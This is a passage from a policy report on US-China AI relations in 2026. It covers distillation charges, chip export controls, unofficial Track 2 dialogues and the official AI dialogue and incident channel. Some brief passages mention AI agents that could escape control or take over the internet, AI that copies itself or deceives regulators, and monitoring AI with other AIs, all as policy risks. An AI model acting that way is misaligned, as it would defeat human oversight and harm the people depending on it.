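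None of this makes the basic accusation false, and Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts suggests that the activity was substantial. The evidence against the Chinese government is weaker. The agencies say that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

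China's commerce ministry denied the charge the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that distil Chinese models, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' profits, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese developers. The ministry said China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue.

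The charge of a double standard is only partly fair. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights and invite others to build on them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. The ministry calls the American companies' geographical restrictions unfair, but it doesn't explain why a company should have to sell its product to everyone.

American officials aren't entirely consistent either. The agencies see distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. On the day they published the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to the Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In an April memo, Kratsios had called distillation a fragile foundation for a model, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses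 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Perhaps both views hold, because distillation lets a developer narrow a lead cheaply but leaves it with nothing to copy once it has caught up.

Distillation is mainly a reason not to give Chinese companies closer access to closed models, but it could also complicate joint safety testing. The agencies advise American developers to alter their models' answers quietly when they suspect distillation. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want developers to treat safety researchers differently and tell them about such changes. But a Chinese auditor who sent thousands of test questions to Claude would look much like a distiller, and might grade deliberately weakened answers. Any agreement on testing would need a way to register the auditors. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*,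 George Chen of The Asia Group suggested that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings.

### Sacks's objection that nobody can verify

David Sacks's objection applies most directly to a safety agreement. He said on Fox News in September that China had already rejected a slowdown in the most advanced AI, and that Washington couldn't check whether China kept any promise. The United States could verify what the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, but with China, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

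He has a strong case when the promise is to slow down. Satellite photos can show a missile silo but not what a data centre is training, and methods for checking this from inside the data centre are still immature.

The objection is much weaker for products on the market. American testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, and they can test many closed ones through their online services. A developer could still hide a dangerous model and never sell it, but a commercial framework wouldn't cover that model.

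Washington's own chip rules also depend on records it can't fully check. The January rule relies on Chinese buyers to screen their customers, and the November one depends on data centres around the world knowing how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. Sacks could reply that Washington can stop selling to a buyer who cheats, but can't recover the months it lost by honouring a pause that China ignored. That difference is real, and it suggests starting with promises that would do little harm if the other side broke them.

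Beijing has a similar objection. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that its safety rules bind American companies. The demand was awkward for Washington because the American review was still voluntary.

### Amodei's combination of controls and cooperation

Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports both chip controls and cooperation with China. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and he called for continued restrictions on sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and that a worldwide slowdown "will require cooperation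 with China". In a television interview, he said the two countries should aim for a speed limit on AI progress in the long term, but he thought it would be very difficult.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first half of this position, since Chinese models are its cheapest competitors and it doesn't sell in China. The position is still coherent for some kinds of cooperation. Two countries can withhold technology from each other and still agree to report escaped AI agents, because each benefits from the reports no matter what chips it has. The position is much harder to defend for a slowdown, because China would have to accept a limit on how fast it develops AI while it was behind and short of chips.

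Beijing rejected the essay within two days. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. An editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither answered Amodei's warning about agents. On the day of the editorial, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay about American models that can find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks. He considered them a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Amodei and Chen worry about similar abilities, but each worries most about the other country having them.

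Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made the best objection. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" It could include an incident channel or shared test procedures. Amodei's speed limit would require offering China something more, and he rules out the obvious candidate, chips.

Amodei had no more success in the United States, where Trump called the efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the country.

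### What the controls have achieved

The best evidence that the controls work is China's shortage of computing power, but this evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic, which wants to keep the controls, attributes the American lead in computing power partly to them and partly to American and allied innovation. Industry observers told Euronews that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training. Neither account shows the size of the shortage or how much of it the controls caused.

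Chinese companies have also found ways round the controls. Nvidia's B300 chips, which belong to the restricted Blackwell generation, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. One discovery can't show how common this is, but the November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies time to get a licence, so American officials evidently think some of them were renting out chips on a large scale. If the officials are right, Chinese companies were getting round the earlier controls, and Kimi K3's closeness to the frontier is weak evidence of what China could do with its own chips.

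TrendForce's forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34% to 21% in 2026 is harder to interpret. Opponents of the controls can argue that Huawei is taking over Nvidia's customers. Supporters can answer that market share doesn't measure quantity, and that Chinese companies may be buying nearly all their chips at home and still not have enough. American controls can't be the only cause of the fall, since Beijing turned away licensed H200s.

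This evidence suggests that the controls have held back Chinese computing power much more than Chinese models. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap through clever engineering, rented chips and some distillation, though nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed. Washington is now trying to block chip rental and distillation, so the next year should be informative. If Chinese models fall further behind in late 2027, the case for controls will look much stronger than it does now, but if they keep pace, it will be hard to argue that chips matter most.

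### The case for selling

Nvidia has generally favoured some sales to China, arguing that they would build an American ecosystem for AI. It also wants a more open relationship with China because so many AI researchers work there. Developers write software to suit the chips they have, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips will probably publish models that run best on them, which helps Nvidia wherever people download those models. If the laboratory has to use Huawei's chips, its models will eventually help Huawei in the same way.

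Nvidia plainly wants the revenue too, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, and Kessler gave much the same reason for the H200 licences. Nvidia has also accepted some limits. According to Tom's Hardware, it told data-centre operators in early November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

The ecosystem argument would have been stronger in 2022, before China had made much progress with its own chips. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said that the November rule wouldn't stop China's progress in AI and might hurt American sales. They may well be right that controls encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But relaxing the controls no longer reverses this, because Beijing now discourages purchases of American chips even when Washington allows them. Nvidia could probably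 sell many more chips to Chinese companies abroad, where Chinese customs officers have no authority, but Washington has just restricted those sales.

Critics also say the controls destroy the trust needed for safety talks. The November rule came out days before Xi was due to host Trump in Shenzhen and shortly before the expected first session of the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* said the rule might overshadow both events. The two presidents met anyway and reached their understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions. The September agreements had also survived the distillation advisory, which the agencies published less than two weeks before Bessent's talks in New York.

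Chip controls evidently don't prevent small agreements that serve both countries. A commercial framework would need far more trust, because Chinese companies would have to let American rules or auditors affect what they may sell. Beijing would want some assurance that a failed safety test wouldn't be used to justify the next export restriction, and Washington has so far refused to negotiate on that subject.

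## What the unofficial talks have produced

Experts can discuss subjects that their governments refuse to negotiate. In Track 2 talks, American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI, models that escape human control and even chip controls, and they have published glossaries, essays and dozens of recommendations. It is hard to tell whether either government has acted on the recommendations.

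### How a meeting works

The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Fu Ying, a veteran Chinese diplomat, and John Allen, a retired American general, started it. The participants are mostly scholars, technical experts and former officials such as Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under Biden.

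*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes the routine from the Chinese side. The two institutes choose the venue, topics and guests together, and hold in-person meetings in third countries. They kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. Real cases of military AI were scarce, so they invented scenarios, such as a commander who uses a large model to help make battlefield decisions. They invite officials to observe, and they send summary reports to government departments.

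Private money pays for at least some of these talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two non-profit funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, lists its dialogue on the digital economy under General Atlantic, an investment company. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, supported a separate dialogue in Beijing that covered AI and nuclear security. Some sponsors have business or political interests in better relations, though they don't necessarily influence the conclusions.

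All participants speak off the record. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several of these talks in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, said that people talk more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. A retired officer, for example, can suggest a limit on AI in drones without committing anyone to it. Observers and summary reports carry well-received ideas to people who can act on them, and both governments can deny any connection with ideas that are badly received.

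Officials also use the talks to test their own ideas. Beijing cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that her side used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks in November 2023. Beran's account is specific and firsthand, but it concerns military communications rather than AI, and she has an interest in telling it because she is about to become president of the National Committee.

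### What the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has published

The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its main publications are:

- **A glossary of AI terms**, which the two teams have published in three reports. The first six terms, discussed in Munich in February 2024, included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality".
- **Essays on military crises**, in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Members of both delegations discuss how an AI failure could start a crisis between states and what the two countries could do beforehand.
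- **Essays on criminals and terrorists**, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the report of 2026.
- **A Chinese collection**, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Its five essays deal with safety, cooperation, artificial general intelligence, military uses and disinformation.

The glossary contains less agreement than Xiao and Zhu's report of a consensus on 25 terms might suggest. Brookings explains that, for the first six terms, the teams compared definitions their governments had already published instead of trying to write shared ones. The comparison is still useful, because negotiators who know they mean different things by "autonomy" can avoid signing a text that each side interprets differently.

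In the military essays, Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides a crisis into four phases: a technical failure or government decision, the action that follows, the damage, and the other side's response. She compares ways of choosing which dangers to tackle first, ranking them by risk, by the number of scenarios that could lead to them, or by how soon the technology will be ready, and finds no good reason to trust one method more than the others. In a more practical reply, Kahl suggests an agreed classification of incidents, advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and a rule that a human must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns that human control is often a formality, because the person approving the machine's decision has little real chance to stop it.

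The 2026 report on non-state actors is also a set of signed essays, and the two delegations didn't adopt it as a joint position. In it, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes that the two countries agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, so that a terrorist refused by an American model couldn't turn to a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. He also proposes that they share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and set up emergency channels for cases such as a criminal group disguising an attack on one country as the work of the other.

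Chan's guidelines come closest to a framework for controlling commercial AI. They would work reasonably well for models that people use through an online service. But Chan doesn't explain how they would cover open-weight models, whose users can remove the guardrails.

The three replies differ. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thinks Chan's ideas make sense but doubts that they are enough, because computers and biology laboratories are harder to monitor than missile sites. Such essays can go much further than officials can, and his ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. Qi Haotian wants small, practical steps that don't slow the spread of useful AI to poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argues that bilateral cooperation can't contain a technology that spreads so easily, and wants the United Nations involved.

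In September 2026, the two governments agreed on an incident channel that resembles Chan's emergency line. According to Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Treasury officials had signalled before the May summit that the presidents would discuss "threats from nonstate actors". The report may not deserve credit for both, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, had given officials a more urgent reason to worry about criminals with AI.

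### Did the talks make the Lima statement possible?

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, made the most ambitious claim for Track 2 when he told KPBS that this statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

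The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both armed forces free to use AI in related systems, such as those that detect an attack, and provides no way to check compliance. Camp and Bachman call it the most significant advance from the official contacts on AI, whose results they otherwise describe as modest. Zheng calls it "largely symbolic". Both descriptions seem fair. Kahl has proposed adding a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

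The best evidence for Shanahan's claim is the timing. In the spring of 2024, before the Geneva meeting and at least six months before Lima, Brookings reported that the two teams already agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. So the participants didn't invent their role afterwards. Both governments could have learned of the agreement from the observers and summary reports, and Beran's account shows that Biden's staff paid attention to such talks.

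All this evidence comes from participants, but the Brookings article is more persuasive than a later recollection because it was written before anyone knew what the presidents would say. It shows that the experts agreed first and that officials had a chance to hear about the agreement, but not that officials acted because of it.

The idea was also available outside the talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment publicly suggested the same commitment in February 2024 and called it "not a huge sacrifice", according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use American nuclear weapons. Washington therefore already had the principle and needed Beijing to accept it publicly. The talks may well have helped with that by showing that Chinese experts close to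 the government had no objection. "Only possible" overstates their role, and testing even the weaker claim that they helped would require evidence from the officials who negotiated the statement, preferably the Chinese ones.

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the same dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. The value of that help is doubtful, because five years of contact between experts did not prevent the two sides from arriving with different ideas of the agenda. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" for that reason in the podcast *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026).

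### Scientists, visitors and other dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from both countries, focus instead on the models themselves. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dialogues' Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI's risks, and that a later statement from Beijing set specific red lines, including AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators. The Beijing statement is more useful for commercial rules, because an auditor could test whether a model can copy itself to another machine and refuse to certify it if it can. But both statements commit only the scientists who signed them.

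In April 2026, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early warning signs. Karson Elmgren discussed ways to monitor AI systems, including by using other AIs. Mark Beall drew on Western and Confucian traditions to make a philosophical case for restraint. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue.

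Their account contains no agreed text and doesn't mention export controls, though Beall wrote separately that his hosts in Beijing always complained about those controls first. A published summary of a Track 2 trip can evidently leave out one of the main subjects discussed.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts, but *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives his own views, not the results of those talks. He thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He says they should not share the prompts that draw out sensitive data, or specialist knowledge of biology. He also rejects any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety.

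Several broader dialogues touched on AI or technology in 2026. In April the National Committee's chair, Charlene Barshefsky, led the American side at an economic dialogue, according to SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). In May a separate body, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, held its annual talks. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) report that participants saw stabilising the relationship as the most realistic near-term aim. In August the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society brought about 40 people to Beijing for a Track 1.5 meeting that explored cooperation on AI and other subjects, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a specific agreement on AI.

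### Where the two countries' documents agree

Organisers need topics on which talks have some chance of success. Siddiqui and colleagues, including Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the nuclear locks, looked for such topics by comparing what the two countries had already written.

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents were government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. The researchers went through them line by line, labelling 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed, and then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that the two countries mostly had different ideas or priorities.

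| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; opaque models; failure in unusual conditions; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; attacks by testers; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Limits on data and computing power; legal liability; disclosure; risk assessments; trial schemes |

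Agreement is strongest on things that hardly anybody opposes, such as reliable products. It is only moderate on evaluations and outside audits, which MacCarthy's certificate depends on. Both countries wanted tests before release, but a Chinese benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Under the Biden administration's order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. Agreement on chip controls is weak, which fits the history of the official talks.

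The sample is now partly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. Newer Chinese guidance places more emphasis on models that escape human control. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently different readers would have labelled the same passage, though two of them judged each case of overlap independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They warn that a topic on which both countries agree isn't necessarily the one most worth discussing.

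One of their recommendations is to hold technical talks on safety standards for commercial products, because companies from both countries increasingly sell AI abroad. These talks would exclude national security. They would suit products like Friedman's smart hip, where the main question is whether the joint works reliably. For cyberattacks and bioweapons, they recommend talks between the governments instead.

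### Recommendations on chips and commercial AI

The results of Track 2 talks on commercial rules, export controls and technology sharing have all been recommendations. They come from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' dialogue on the digital economy, which began in 2019. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, leads the American side. Xu Lin, who used to work for China's economic planning commission and now chairs the China-U.S. Green Fund, leads the Chinese side. After each round, the participants write a "consensus agreement", which the organisers send to agencies in both governments, according to the committee.

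The boldest ideas are in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024), from a December 2023 meeting in Suzhou. It proposes that the governments negotiate "green lanes" in which US and Chinese companies could jointly develop AI for use in either country. The lanes would start with health care, climate change and ordinary business software. The governments would agree on how to review models for unacceptable risks and what data companies could send across the border.

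Suppose an American hospital group and a Chinese developer wanted to build a model that reads X-rays. In a green lane, they would know from the start which anonymised scans they could exchange and which review the model had to pass before hospitals in Ohio and Hangzhou could use it. The green lane would be a small commercial control framework in which the two sides share models and research, the second grade of technology sharing.

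The same list recommends that the governments avoid restricting AI chips on national security grounds. According to the document, the Chinese side argued for this because it believed the most fruitful cooperation would require agreements on access to chips and on data flows. Five months later in Geneva, Americans complained about a stronger version of this link between safety and technology.

Later agreements made more modest proposals. After a round in Washington in October 2024, the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) suggested that the governments consider relaxing chip controls for civilian use, with checks on who used the chips and for what. By the round in Beijing in October 2025, both sides expected the restrictions on advanced chips to continue. The National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2026) recommended permits for chips with uses unrelated to national security,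 a joint technical group to clarify the criteria for licences, and a way for companies to get off the control lists.

The 2025 round made three other proposals about AI that would matter for a commercial framework:

- The two countries should make their methods of evaluating models compatible, which the participants considered more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Each country could then keep its own tests and still understand the other's results.
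- They should begin joint research on models for health care, biotechnology and green technology, and work together on high-quality data for training.
- The organisers should consider a separate dialogue on selling and using AI, covering commercial practices that make products safe and trustworthy.

There is little sign that the governments have followed the advice on chips. Washington's licences for H200 sales resemble what was advised, but they can't have come from the 2025 agreement. The agreement is dated October, but its text mentions the fee on those sales, which Trump announced only in December. Three years after the Suzhou meeting, there is still no green lane, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 went in the opposite direction.

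### Who takes part, and how anyone can judge the results

Many of the same people keep meeting. Five of the eight American delegates in Beijing in October 2025 had attended both previous rounds, including Paul Triolo, who is known for arguing that the chip controls should be loosened. The Chinese side included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a leading figure in the Brookings dialogue. Familiarity helps people speak frankly, and Ding's history of nuclear cooperation suggests that such relationships take years to build. But an agreement among people who already favour engagement is a poor guide to what Congress or David Sacks would accept. Beall's trip is a useful exception, because common ground found by a supporter of tighter controls is more convincing in Washington.

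Many of the Chinese experts have ties to the state. Tsinghua is a public university, and the 2024 digital economy delegation included a serving official of Beijing's city government. Americans therefore can't always tell whether an expert is giving a personal opinion or an official position. But the ties are also part of the reason for talking to these experts, since one with no access to officials could do little with a good idea. Even with these ties, the talks need approval from above. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Chan as saying at a Brookings event in October 2026 that AI talks need a "green light from the top in China".

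The talks may currently have weaker ties to the American government than to the Chinese government. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in these dialogues than earlier administrations did. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, which runs its own talks, said such talks need support from both governments and can't fill a vacuum of leadership.

Few AI companies attend. The delegate lists for the last three digital economy rounds include an insurance company and an American technology trade association, but no frontier developer. This is a serious weakness for a group recommending rules for commercial AI, because no delegate would have to submit a model for review or could say what a review would cost. The participants seem to agree, since in their latest text they ask for AI companies to join. Singer also wants American developers to advise on official talks, partly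 so that nobody gives away trade secrets by accident, though he warns that developers have their own interests.

Outsiders can't check what happens in a confidential meeting. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, answered sceptics on the institution's podcast by saying that such talks produce ideas, not policies, and that governments remain free to ignore them. Officials also have too little time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" of every problem, so they depend on outsiders for some of their thinking. Hass added that progress comes suddenly, after several meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

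These replies are reasonable, but they make failure hard to recognise. A dialogue without results can always be defended on the grounds that an advance is still to come, and deniability makes success hard to prove. The best remedy available is to publish dated ideas before any government adopts them, which is why Shanahan's claim about Lima deserves some belief. The digital economy dialogue has been more open than most by this standard, and its record shows that neither government has taken up its main proposals on chips and green lanes.

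## The official AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva meeting. Trump and Xi also discussed AI at three summits that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They put very little in writing. The September texts contain two commitments on AI, to hold a dialogue and to set up an incident channel. Evidence for anything further comes mostly from speeches and interviews, nearly all of them American.

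### The Beijing summit in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, cited in China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026), the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue. The governments didn't formally establish one until September.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected companies in April. Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI, and the Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks repair their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard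 Most Powerful Models*.

Taken literally, his protocol would have ruled out publishing the weights of powerful models, which would have been a drastic restriction on commercial AI. The September texts contain nothing similar.

Bessent also said that Washington would put American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing wants to help write the rules, so it was unlikely to accept this description of joint talks.

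The two sides gave opposite reasons for the talks. Bessent thought they were possible only because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each explanation favors the side that gave it. Another possible explanation is that both governments needed to protect their banks and power grids from the new models, whoever was ahead.

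### New York and Washington in September

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and White House security staff, by contrast, had led the Geneva talks.

One advantage of moving to an economic channel is that Bessent can probably get a decision from Trump faster than a State Department expert could, because he is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The drawback is that He Lifeng's team has to discuss safety with a department that also negotiates over trade and helped write the November rule on renting chips.

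*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the New York talks the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Sing Tao Daily, Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents.

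Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. These statements are compatible only if AI can be kept under human control without new rules.

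Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the official Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
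| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says "AI" and mentions no new term |

The texts contain little of substance, and they agree on all of it. They differ mainly on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to use its own term.

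The term "super intelligence" does no harm as long as Washington uses it as a synonym for AI. But researchers usually use it to mean a machine far more capable than any human, and in that sense a channel for "SI incidents" wouldn't cover an ordinary agent that had hacked a hospital. Defining "incident" would settle which cases the channel covers, whatever each side called the technology.

### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

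Bessent described the dialogue most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the body behind the unofficial talks on the digital economy. He said that it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected an exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology, in addition to the exchange on testing models before release. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

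The speech is much more specific about the dialogue than the September texts are. "Exchange views on risks and benefits" could cover almost any discussion, whereas an exchange of testing practices gives officials a definite subject and a reason to bring engineers. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and no published Chinese text commits Beijing to the same agenda.

Reports differ on when the November exchange was supposed to happen. The Korea Times interpreted the White House text as referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, later reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November, eight days after that meeting, and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th or whether the incident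 channel is operating.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control. The account attributes no remark on AI to Trump and doesn't mention the incident channel, testing, guardrails or military AI.

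The claim that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and a financial news site is weak evidence for an agreement between two presidents. The same article says that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, which would have made it hard to agree on guardrails for it.

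The closest thing to official support is a remark by Trump, who told reporters at the White House the next day that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. These remarks are decent evidence that Trump believed they had agreed on something, but not that the two governments have a list of guardrails, and companies in either country can't yet tell from any of this what they must do differently.

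*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that the presidents had already reached consensus on a range of issues and that their working teams should now put it into practice. This is good advice for AI, but the teams would first have to find out what the presidents had agreed on.

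### The understanding on military decisions

The most specific claim about Shenzhen is that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent announced it on CNBC on 20 November. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with such an agreement, but it concerns AI in general rather than military decisions specifically.

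Bessent also described it in two different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would forbid a warship's defences from shooting down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer, but the second would probably allow it, since intercepting one missile is hardly a major action.

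Washington almost certainly means the second, narrower version. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. It therefore has no more reason than the Pentagon to prefer the broad version.

Liao supports the understanding but told VOA that it needs clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. He expects that without them, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Participants in the unofficial talks have written some that the governments could build on.

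The understanding is useful even in this form, because it is easier to hold a president to a principle he has privately accepted. But it has less force than a law, since a television interview can't bind the Pentagon. Two Senate bills introduced in June would bind it, with the aim of preserving human accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

### What the incident channel has to settle

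The incident channel is the year's most practical result, but it is also the least finished. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

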